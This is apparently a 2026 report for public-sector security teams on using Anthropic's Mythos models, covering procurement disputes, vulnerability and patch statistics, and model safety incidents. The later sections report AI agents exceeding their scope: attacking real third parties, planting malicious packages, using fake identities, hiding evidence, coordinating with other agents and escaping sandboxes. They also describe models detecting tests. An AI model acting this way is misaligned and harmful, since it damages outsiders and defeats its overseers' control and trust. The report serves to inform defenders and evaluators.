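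Appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case before the full court, but this request may have a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive. Morse therefore expected the full court to rehear this case, though three cases are a small sample. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, and there is no public sign of a settlement.

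The Pentagon can keep enforcing the section 4713 designation while the petition is pending, because the appeals court never suspended the designation and its ruling left it as it was. A pending petition normally delays the formal step that puts such a ruling into effect. It is unclear whether that step has happened here, but it makes little practical difference.

It is less certain that Lin's judgment will stand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed her temporary order in the spring, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The September decision doesn't bind the courts in California, but the government can use it to argue that the dispute was about a contract. If a higher court suspended Lin's injunction, the president's February order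 could again stop civilian agencies from using Claude.

### Civilian federal agencies

Civilian agencies may apply for verification and use all three models. The Pentagon's designation doesn't cover their purchases, and Lin's injunction removed the February order as an obstacle for the main agencies that had acted on it. CISA's access to Mythos Preview is a useful precedent because it came while the dispute was still in court.

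The 2026 disputes do not bar civilian agencies in general from using the models. An agency still has to check separately whether the models have the FedRAMP approval its data requires.

The position is **unclear** for agencies that had taken no action on the February order. They won their part of the California case, so the injunction may not bind them. That doesn't forbid them to use Claude, but their leaders could follow the president's order without violating the injunction. An agency's lawyers should check this and whether an appeal has changed anything since August.

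GSA put Claude back on its schedule in April, but it is unclear whether the September ruling led it to change any listings, so offices should also check the current schedule before buying. A civilian office that does work for the Pentagon, as some Energy Department laboratories do, should treat that work as military until someone with authority says otherwise.

### Military bodies

The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Pentagon's other agencies can't buy the models for their systems while the section 4713 designation stands. They can't avoid this by buying through AWS, because the law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as direct contracts. A Navy team that works in GovCloud might find Mythos in the Bedrock catalogue but not be allowed to use it.

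The Pentagon could end this without a court by withdrawing the designation or agreeing on new terms with Anthropic.

It is unclear whether some bodies may use the models. The NSA's use of Mythos Preview suggests that exceptions are possible, but the Pentagon has not explained publicly who can grant them or on what terms. The Coast Guard is a military service, but it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the Pentagon's designation doesn't directly govern its purchases. It would still need to keep the models away from any system it shares with the Pentagon.

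### Defence contractors

A contractor's position depends on the job.

A Pentagon contractor may use Mythos to protect its own payroll system, or in work for civilian or commercial customers, unless one of its contracts forbids it. Hegseth's announcement would have banned this, but Lin found that he had no authority to do so. Government lawyers had already told her that the section 3252 designation didn't stop Pentagon contractors from using Claude in other work. Booz Allen publicly supported the November launch, so it presumably thinks it can keep its Pentagon work separate from its other work.

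A contractor is **barred** from building Claude into a product or service that it supplies to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit accepted that integration into the department's information systems "by the Department or its contractors" is a risk.

It is **unclear** whether a contractor may use Mythos to look for flaws in the source code of a military radar. This is the hardest case, and the GovCloud offer seems made for it. The model would read the code in GovCloud and no part of the model would go into the radar, so this is arguably not integration. But if Mythos also writes a patch, its output goes into a Pentagon system, which might count as integration.

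In March, government lawyers said that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. That would cover the radar patch, but the lawyers were discussing section 3252, and there is no public statement that the same holds for section 4713. They also said that the Pentagon could forbid such use by other means. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had told officials to write the restriction into all current and future contracts.

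A contractor could comply with ITAR and still break its contract, so it should get written approval from the Pentagon official responsible for the contract before it submits any code. Some contractors may decide that this is too much trouble. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping would be safest for a company whose work is almost all military, but expensive for one with many civilian customers.

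The rules for ITAR data are simpler outside Pentagon work. A company that builds a controlled spacecraft part for NASA, for example, could use Mythos in GovCloud without being affected by the designation, as long as it doesn't supply the same part to the military.

### State and local governments

States, counties and cities may use the models, because the February order was addressed to federal agencies and the designation concerns the Pentagon's supply chain. The state benefits office can apply for Defense Access and scan its portal whatever the courts decide about the Pentagon.

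No federal measure in these disputes bars state or local use as such, but a public body that works for the Pentagon has to follow the same rules as any other defence contractor. For instance, a state university with a military research laboratory could use Mythos on its student records system but could not build it into what the laboratory delivers.

It is **unclear** whether some public bodies may use the models, and the National Guard is the most awkward case. Its units usually answer to a state governor, but the Pentagon pays for much of their equipment and they use military networks. A Guard cyber team helping a county after an attack could use county computers one day and Pentagon computers the next. It would need separate permission to use the models on military systems.

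States and cities also have their own rules on buying AI, and some may require a security review or a public tender before a team can use a new model. The security team should ask its procurement office which rules apply before it applies to Anthropic.

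## How much have defenders found with Mythos, and how much has been fixed?

Organisations that used Mythos through Project Glasswing reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how many of these have been fixed. The best figures on fixes come from a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers. By 2 November, maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported, or about 12%.

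### Where the 129,000 comes from

The figure appears in Anthropic's November announcement to public bodies, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic surveyed its Glasswing partners, who did the counting themselves, and the total covers only some of them.

It is unclear what a partner had to do to call a flaw verified. One company may have reproduced every flaw on a test system, while another may have relied on its engineers' judgment.

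Anthropic said that more than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated critical or high severity, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count also covers 5,500 verified flaws from Anthropic's open-source scanning, so about a quarter of the combined total is serious. The true share could be higher if some flaws have not been rated yet.

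Anthropic called the figures a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". If "impact" means the number of flaws, the true total would be more than 600,000. The multiplier would make sense if about a fifth of the partners answered the survey and the others had found as much. The others may well have found less, because partners with impressive results had more reason to answer.

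The number also has limits that a better survey could fix:

- It doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired.
- Two partners that use the same open-source library may both have counted the same flaw in it.
- Some of the flaws would have turned up anyway, through older tools or ordinary testing.

Anthropic wrote in May that one partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Another partner, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic*.

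Mozilla's result is more useful to an agency than the 129,000 figure because it counts repairs and compares them with those for an earlier version of the same product. It also shows that a well-staffed team can quickly fix hundreds of flaws in code it controls.

### One analyst, eight systems, twelve days

A Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems over twelve days, covering between eleven and twelve repositories a day. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention how many flaws the analyst found or how many Booz Allen fixed.

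The "several months" for a larger team is Booz Allen's own estimate. The announcement doesn't describe any team that did the same review by hand, or give the size of the team in the estimate. If the estimate meant three people working for three months, they would put in about 190 working days, which would make the analyst roughly fifteen times as fast.

The security company Tenable ran the same model on its own code for more than 30 days and made a smaller claim, that the model makes one senior researcher as productive as five. Both companies sell security services, and neither figure comes from a controlled trial.

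It is also unclear whether the twelve days include checking the results. If they end with the model's last report, while the several months include confirming each flaw and writing it up, the comparison overstates how much time the model saves. Repairs would take additional time, and the teams that run the eight systems would probably have to do most of them.

### From candidate to patch in open-source software

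Anthropic's open-source scanning is easier to check because the company publishes its numbers on a dashboard and keeps a public ledger with one entry per finding. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The project's name and the type of flaw stay secret until the end of the disclosure window, the time Anthropic gives a maintainer to prepare a fix.

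Findings pass through several stages:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The first row counts candidates. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Outside firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates and confirmed nearly all of those. But Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rest may contain a higher share of false alarms.

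By November, Anthropic's partners had sent maintainers 1,862 reports of flaws that an outside firm had confirmed. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without that check, partly because some maintainers asked for everything. Since direct reports don't wait for review, the number of reports can keep growing even when the reviewers fall behind.

The share of flaws that have been patched has grown since the spring. In April, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to Fortune (2026). By late May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws reported to them, and by November they had patched 12%.

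The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged, however, fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Many of the later reports were recent, which explains some of the drop, but the drop also fits with maintainers having more reports than they can handle.

The backlog has also grown. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out the candidates it already had. Between the two dates in the table, scanning added about 91 candidates a day, while the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day. At that pace Anthropic would never catch up. The real backlog is smaller than this suggests, since many candidates will turn out to be repeats or false alarms. The two dashboards also aren't directly comparable, because the May one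 covered only Mythos Preview, while the November one includes other Claude models.

### Did maintainers fix 4% or 12%?

VulnCheck's figures look much worse than Anthropic's. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that in November Garrity counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

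The article also says that less than 0.5% of everything found has been fixed. The correct figure is 0.57%, and the comparison is unfair because it divides fixes by unchecked candidates.

The 4% and 12% figures differ because the ledger and the dashboard record repairs differently. The dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which a maintainer has released a fix, and 217 of those are also marked "fixed" in the ledger, according to *Glasswing* (2026) from the German site KIberblick.

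A deliberate delay in publication may explain part of the difference. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch to publish the technical details, so that users could install the patch first. If the ledger lists a flaw as fixed only once the details are published, it would omit recent patches.

But the wait can't explain the whole gap between the dashboard and the ledger. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202 fixed ones. By November, all 421 patches were more than 45 days old, yet the ledger had gained just 15 fixes. Anthropic has probably been slow to update the ledger.

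VulnCheck's most damaging claim, made in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while recording only 15 more fixes. The ledger did gain only 15 fixes in that period, but the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208.

The 12% figure is therefore the better estimate of how much maintainers have fixed. That share is still low, and it has fallen since September, when Garrity's figures imply that maintainers had patched about 18% of roughly 2,300 reported flaws. The number of reports has since more than doubled, while patches have risen by half.

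Neither percentage covers all of Project Glasswing. KIberblick points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. An agency that scans its own code is in a similar position, so the 12% figure doesn't predict how much it would fix.

### Which of VulnCheck's other criticisms hold up

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but matches with other people's findings don't count as duplicates under Anthropic's definition.

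By early October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. Its November total, which excluded duplicates and some withdrawn findings, was 3,225. Roughly one in three of the October reports may have been duplicates.

Garrity has better evidence for the original worry. By September, the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck doubts the 94.2% true positive rate because Anthropic has since withdrawn findings or marked them as duplicates. The rate covers only findings that an outside firm reviewed, and it counts a bug as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

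Experience with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how much the definition matters. In May, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg examined five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. In November, he said that of 34 newer reports, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still waiting to be judged. He had rejected 76% of those he had judged.

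VulnCheck traces the newer reports to an Anthropic service that sends findings without human review, so they don't directly contradict the 94.2% figure. They also come from a single project. The radare2 maintainer, who used the same service, spotted no false positives in 372 reports. The contrast may arise because a crash can be real and easy to reproduce but useless to an attacker, so a maintainer who accepts any real bug will accept many more reports than one who accepts only vulnerabilities.

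**Severity.** Claude often overrates how serious a flaw is. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity's September analysis for VulnCheck. In May, the outside reviewers agreed with only 62% of the high and critical ratings they checked. If an agency repairs flaws in the order of Claude's ratings, nearly all of them will be at the top of its list.

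**Exploitation.** VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 by early November. Attackers are known to have used two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. Garrity sees this as a reason to doubt that the findings were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. That is a fair criticism of the launch publicity but a weaker one of the defensive work, because the point of finding flaws early is to prevent attackers from using them.

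KIberblick notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest, since VulnCheck ends its post by promoting its own products. KIberblick has an interest too, because it runs a rival AI search for flaws. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects, and credits this to checking every finding before sending it.

That works out to eight findings per project, compared with Anthropic's average of about seven and a half, so volume per project doesn't explain the difference in repair rates. However, averages don't show whether a few projects received hundreds of reports. Better checking may explain the difference, but KIberblick's sample is small and its reports may be older.

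### What Anthropic has done about it

Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment before publication. It had already conceded the main point a month earlier, when it launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October and acknowledged that Glasswing's findings had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws was easier than ever.

The Cyber Mission started with two areas, critical infrastructure and open-source software. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to draw on security companies' expertise for the infrastructure work. Eleven companies, including CrowdStrike and Hitachi, signed up at the start. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a caveat that infrastructure systems are "hard to defend in many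 ways that AI cannot fix".

Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, the free service that radare2 used, sends findings straight to the open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand and lacked the people to review more.

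This gets information to maintainers faster, but they then have to check it themselves. Some may prefer that to waiting a year to hear about a flaw already on Anthropic's list. Others are struggling. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because it was receiving too many reports from all sources. In May, Anthropic had started working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

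The next change puts more pressure on maintainers. In mid-November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027:

- Maintainers will have 30 days to fix a high or critical flaw before Anthropic discloses it, and 45 days for any other. Both deadlines used to be 90 days.
- If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.
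- Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before it shares the full technical details.

Anthropic's reason for the shorter deadlines is that a flaw no longer stays secret for 90 days. If one model can find it, another probably can too, and Anthropic reports that this is becoming more common. That is a good reason to hurry, but volunteers have no more time to fix flaws than they did before. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

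The same post confirms Garrity's complaint from June that Anthropic had let some high- and critical-severity flaws pass its own 90-day deadline without disclosing them. Anthropic is now giving the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days before it publishes the reports.

From January, Anthropic may publish details of serious open-source software flaws that have no patch. Government websites run on plenty of open-source software, so public bodies should prepare for this even if they never use Mythos. An agency with an accurate list of the components it uses could check within hours whether a newly published flaw affects it, instead of having to search every system.

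### Why repairs take so long

The missing permission check that lets people read each other's files through the benefits portal may take ten lines of code to fix in the records service, but the fix could still take months to reach the live system.

Somebody first has to confirm the flaw. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, for open-source reports that means reproducing the problem, rating it, checking whether a fix already exists and writing enough detail for the maintainer to repair it safely. The benefits office can skip some of the reporting, but it needs a person who knows its access rules, and that person probably has another job.

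Then the office has to rank the flaw against all the others, and it can't leave this to the model, which may not have information about how the office uses the system.

The model drafts the patch, so writing it should be quick. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password tested how good such drafts are. They asked Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, both with relaxed cyber safeguards, to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, the information the models received and the number of attempts. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the software does.

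Few patches passed. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. In the records service, such a patch could block requests from the portal but still let a second program fetch any file.

Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult flaws, and both models are older than Mythos 5.2, so the failure rate for a routine repair today is probably lower. Their advice that skilled engineers who know the code should supervise the work still seems right, because a bad patch can make people believe a flaw is gone when it isn't.

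The office also has to test the patch with the systems around it. Security teams do this to avoid crashes, and many fixes require taking a system offline for a while, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. A stricter permission check could lock out a caseworker who covers for a colleague in another district. If the office discovers this only after installing the patch, some claimants may not get paid.

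The fix then needs approval. A security provider named Meghu told one outlet, in a report reposted by longform.social, that organisations have formal processes for changing important systems, fixed periods for regulatory tests, and "change blackouts" when nobody may alter anything. A benefits office, for example, might have a blackout during the monthly payment run. These rules exist because careless changes have broken systems before, and dropping them would replace one risk with another.

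Old systems make every step harder. There may be no test copy, and the people who wrote the code may have retired. Other systems belong to a vendor, so the office can only report the flaw and wait. Anthropic's new policy allows longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing a technical standard that many products share.

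A released patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" doesn't mean the fix has reached them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The delay has become more dangerous because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw. When Anthropic gave Mythos a set of patched Windows kernel flaws, the model built eight exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, according to Axios.

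Published averages can make repairs look faster than they are. Techzine reported that high and critical flaws in open-source software took an average of two weeks to patch in May. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, which would leave out those taking the longest to fix.

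Organisations that scan their own code can fix vulnerabilities much faster because they don't have to contact someone outside and wait for a reply. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's customers used Claude Security and the older Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. An agency has the same advantage for software it wrote and runs itself, but little of it for products it buys.

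### Federal deadlines

Federal civilian agencies have less freedom than private companies to decide how fast they patch. On 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells them how to decide what to repair first. TechInformed lists the criteria:

- whether the affected system is exposed
- whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used
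- whether attackers can automate the exploit
- how much control or damage a successful attack would allow

In the highest-risk cases, agencies have three days to act. Normal approval can easily take longer, so an agency needs an emergency procedure that lets someone approve a patch or take the system offline at short notice.

The criteria suit a team with a long list of findings from Mythos, because most of the criteria depend little on how alarming a flaw looks in the code. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. If CISA's catalogue shows a similar proportion, few of these findings would meet the criterion of known exploitation, and an agency could concentrate on those few.

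The catalogue is less useful for custom software because it covers published flaws with CVE numbers. A flaw that Mythos has just found in an agency's own benefits system has neither a CVE number nor a record of attacks, so the agency would have to judge its urgency from the other three criteria. The missing permission check would be urgent by all three, since the portal is public, a script could try every case number, and the files contain medical and bank details. Treating it as a three-day case would be sensible whether or not the directive requires it.

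States, counties and cities don't have to follow the directive, but they can use the same criteria for free. A state office could also write the criteria into its contracts, requiring vendors to fix the most dangerous flaws within a set number of days.

### Who will check the findings?

The evidence from open-source projects supports Anthropic's advice to add people to check and fix findings. In November, Anthropic still had more than 31,000 candidate vulnerabilities that no outside firm had reviewed, despite its money, its own models and the help of six outside security firms.

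If an agency received 372 reports, as radare2 did, and spent two hours checking each one, the checking would take 744 hours, or more than four months of full-time work for one person, before anyone had repaired anything. Adding a developer who knows the system would shorten the queue, but a second analyst who also runs scans would make it longer.

Hiring such a person may be harder than getting access to the model. Tenable says the scarce resource is the expert who judges which findings are real, and warns that a company without one gets "a very fast way to generate findings no one can use". Tal Kollender, founder of the security platform Remedio, made a similar point to Fortune in April, calling a tool like Mythos an "incredibly expensive alarm".

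A team that knows about a flaw can limit the damage before it has a patch, for example by switching off the feature that lets claimants enter a relative's case number. Anthropic's general advice to defenders in May included testing and installing patches faster, setting stricter defaults, using multi-factor authentication and keeping detailed logs, according to The Hacker News. The last three also help against flaws that nobody has found.

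But a list of unrepaired flaws is also a liability. Anyone who steals it gets a guide to the agency's weak points, and officials may later have to explain why they knew about a flaw for a year and didn't fix it. The flaws exist whether or not an agency scans for them, and attackers can look for them too, so an agency tempted to avoid scanning for fear of having to explain itself would be making a mistake.

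A better approach is to scan only as fast as the team can fix flaws. The benefits office could start with the portal, which anyone can reach, and fix the serious flaws there before moving on to internal systems. It could also track how many confirmed flaws are still open after 30 days. If that number keeps rising, the office needs more developers or a vendor that responds faster before it needs another scan.

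## How far can the models be trusted inside government systems?

A security team can reasonably let Mythos 5.2 read its source code and test flaws on a sealed copy of a system, as long as people check the results. Giving it unsupervised access to a live system would be a bad idea. During tests in 2026, earlier Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations unrelated to their task. Newer models do much better in simulations of similar situations, but how much of that improvement carries over to real work is hard to know.

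A verified team gives the model more access than an ordinary customer would. The benefits office might hand over the code for its portal and records service, a login for the test server and tools for running commands, while Anthropic relaxes the safeguards that might interrupt the work. The model could exceed its permission, for example by finding the live database's password in an old settings file and using it. It could break a service that people depend on if one of its tests reaches the live records during the monthly payment run. It could also give the team false assurance, for example by saying that a patch closes a flaw when a second program can still fetch any file. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns models that exceeded their permission.

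### The UK tests of July 2026

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges, to compare a new range with an existing one. Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the runs. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it left internet access on to let them download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

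Mythos 5 went beyond the authorised scope in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project. It expected a machine in the test network to download the altered code, but the project belonged to developers who had no connection to the test. The agent used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the change. When somebody challenged the change publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also wrote that in several cases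 the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

AISI accepts that its test design contributed. In a number of runs, mistaken instructions ruled out the intended solution, which left the model with a task it apparently couldn't complete within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. These flaws are only part of the explanation, because the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

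Security teams can also easily give the model an impossible task. If the benefits office asks it to prove that a flaw is exploitable and the flaw isn't, the model has no legitimate way to succeed.

### Does Anthropic's reply hold for verified teams?

Anthropic replied on 23 October that AISI had turned internet access on deliberately and had disabled the safeguards that protect general-release models such as Fable 5. With those safeguards on, the behaviour would have triggered a flag immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic also expected the safeguards to block the behaviour.

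The point about internet access applies to any agency that properly isolates its test systems, but the one about safeguards applies only in part, because verified teams join the program to have safeguards relaxed. A team using Mythos is therefore less protected than a Fable customer but better protected than AISI was, because AISI had no cyber classifiers running.

How much protection remains probably depends on the tier. Defense Access doesn't cover developing exploits, so the classifiers might stop an agent when it starts writing malicious code. Red Team Access covers exploit development, so a classifier there would also have to determine whether the target's owner had agreed to the attack, and the request may not contain that information. Anthropic's finding concerns Fable 5's safeguards, so a red team can't assume that its own account would block the same behaviour. Anthropic could settle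 this by rerunning the July transcript with each tier's settings and publishing what they block.

A flag is also useful only if somebody acts on it. An agency that uses Bedrock under the retention exemption may have nobody at Anthropic reviewing its flags.

AISI stressed that its set-up did not reflect how the public uses these models. But it warned about capable agents that exceed their authority in an "internal research or privileged-access setting", which is a fair description of where a verified security team works.

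Anthropic's other experiments are more useful to such a team than the argument about settings. The company replayed the GitHub run many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reported that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote the earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that it was dealing with real developers. Reviewing the model's plan before it acts therefore looks much more effective than warning it halfway through.

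### Four incidents in Anthropic's own tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its own testing, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August, it identified a fourth, which had occurred in January 2026, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four but examines only the three disclosed in July in depth.

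The same outside partner, Irregular, built all the exercises. They asked the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and the prompt stated that there was no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope, and the cyber safeguards were off. The incidents differed in how far the models went:

- **Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
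- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- **An early version of Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

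The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly good. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs that the model had seen during the attack, one at a time and without the history. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could often tell that the systems were real, but tended not to when that would have meant giving up. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and did not find a single one.

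An ordinary IT department could make the same mistake as the people who set up these exercises. For example, a developer might copy the benefits portal to a test server and forget that the copy still points to the live records service. The team might then tell the model that it is working on an isolated copy. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that a model might keep treating the copy as isolated even as real claimants' names appear.

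AISI found an attempt to hide evidence and cooperation between agents, neither of which occurred in Anthropic's four cases. An agent edited its activity to hide evidence and left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic called the GitHub episode "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not previously seen anything like it aimed at real people.

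Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That assurance does not cover red teams, which do ask for cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny reported a milder case outside security work, in which Claude got around a paywall to collect Georgia's vote counts during an internal statistics project, without anyone asking it to. Anthropic said the model took only aggregate counts and did not access voter records. In a separate test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

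### Are the newer models safer?

Anthropic and AISI both built simulations to see whether other models would behave as Mythos 5 had. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges. The models could try to finish each challenge by attacking software that belonged to someone outside it.

Anthropic also tests whether models respect the limits of a sandbox. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests. Pogorelec's figures for these tests come from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

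| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by Anthropic: severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% | No figure | No figure |
| Challenges by Järviniemi and colleagues: attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 0.3% | 0% | No figure |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox: use of credentials or files from outside it | 39% | No figure | 3.3% | 3.1% |

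All three tests show a large improvement since Mythos 5, though its size varies between them. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in nearly a third of Anthropic's simulations but almost never tried to deliver an attack in AISI's. The rates evidently depend heavily on the scenario, so they don't predict how the models will behave in an agency's own scans.

The 3.1% rate (one scenario in 32) probably overstates the risk for a team with a well-built sandbox, which won't have the gap that Anthropic left open on purpose. But agencies do leave gaps by accident, and that rate would matter to a team that runs hundreds of scans and has missed a gap. These results don't cover Sonnet 5.5.

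Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later Claude models had become better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 also often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit found this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts.

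Outside checks have also had gaps. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so AISI published its results only after the model's release. Anthropic also became less confident over the summer. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing its uncertainty after the incidents.

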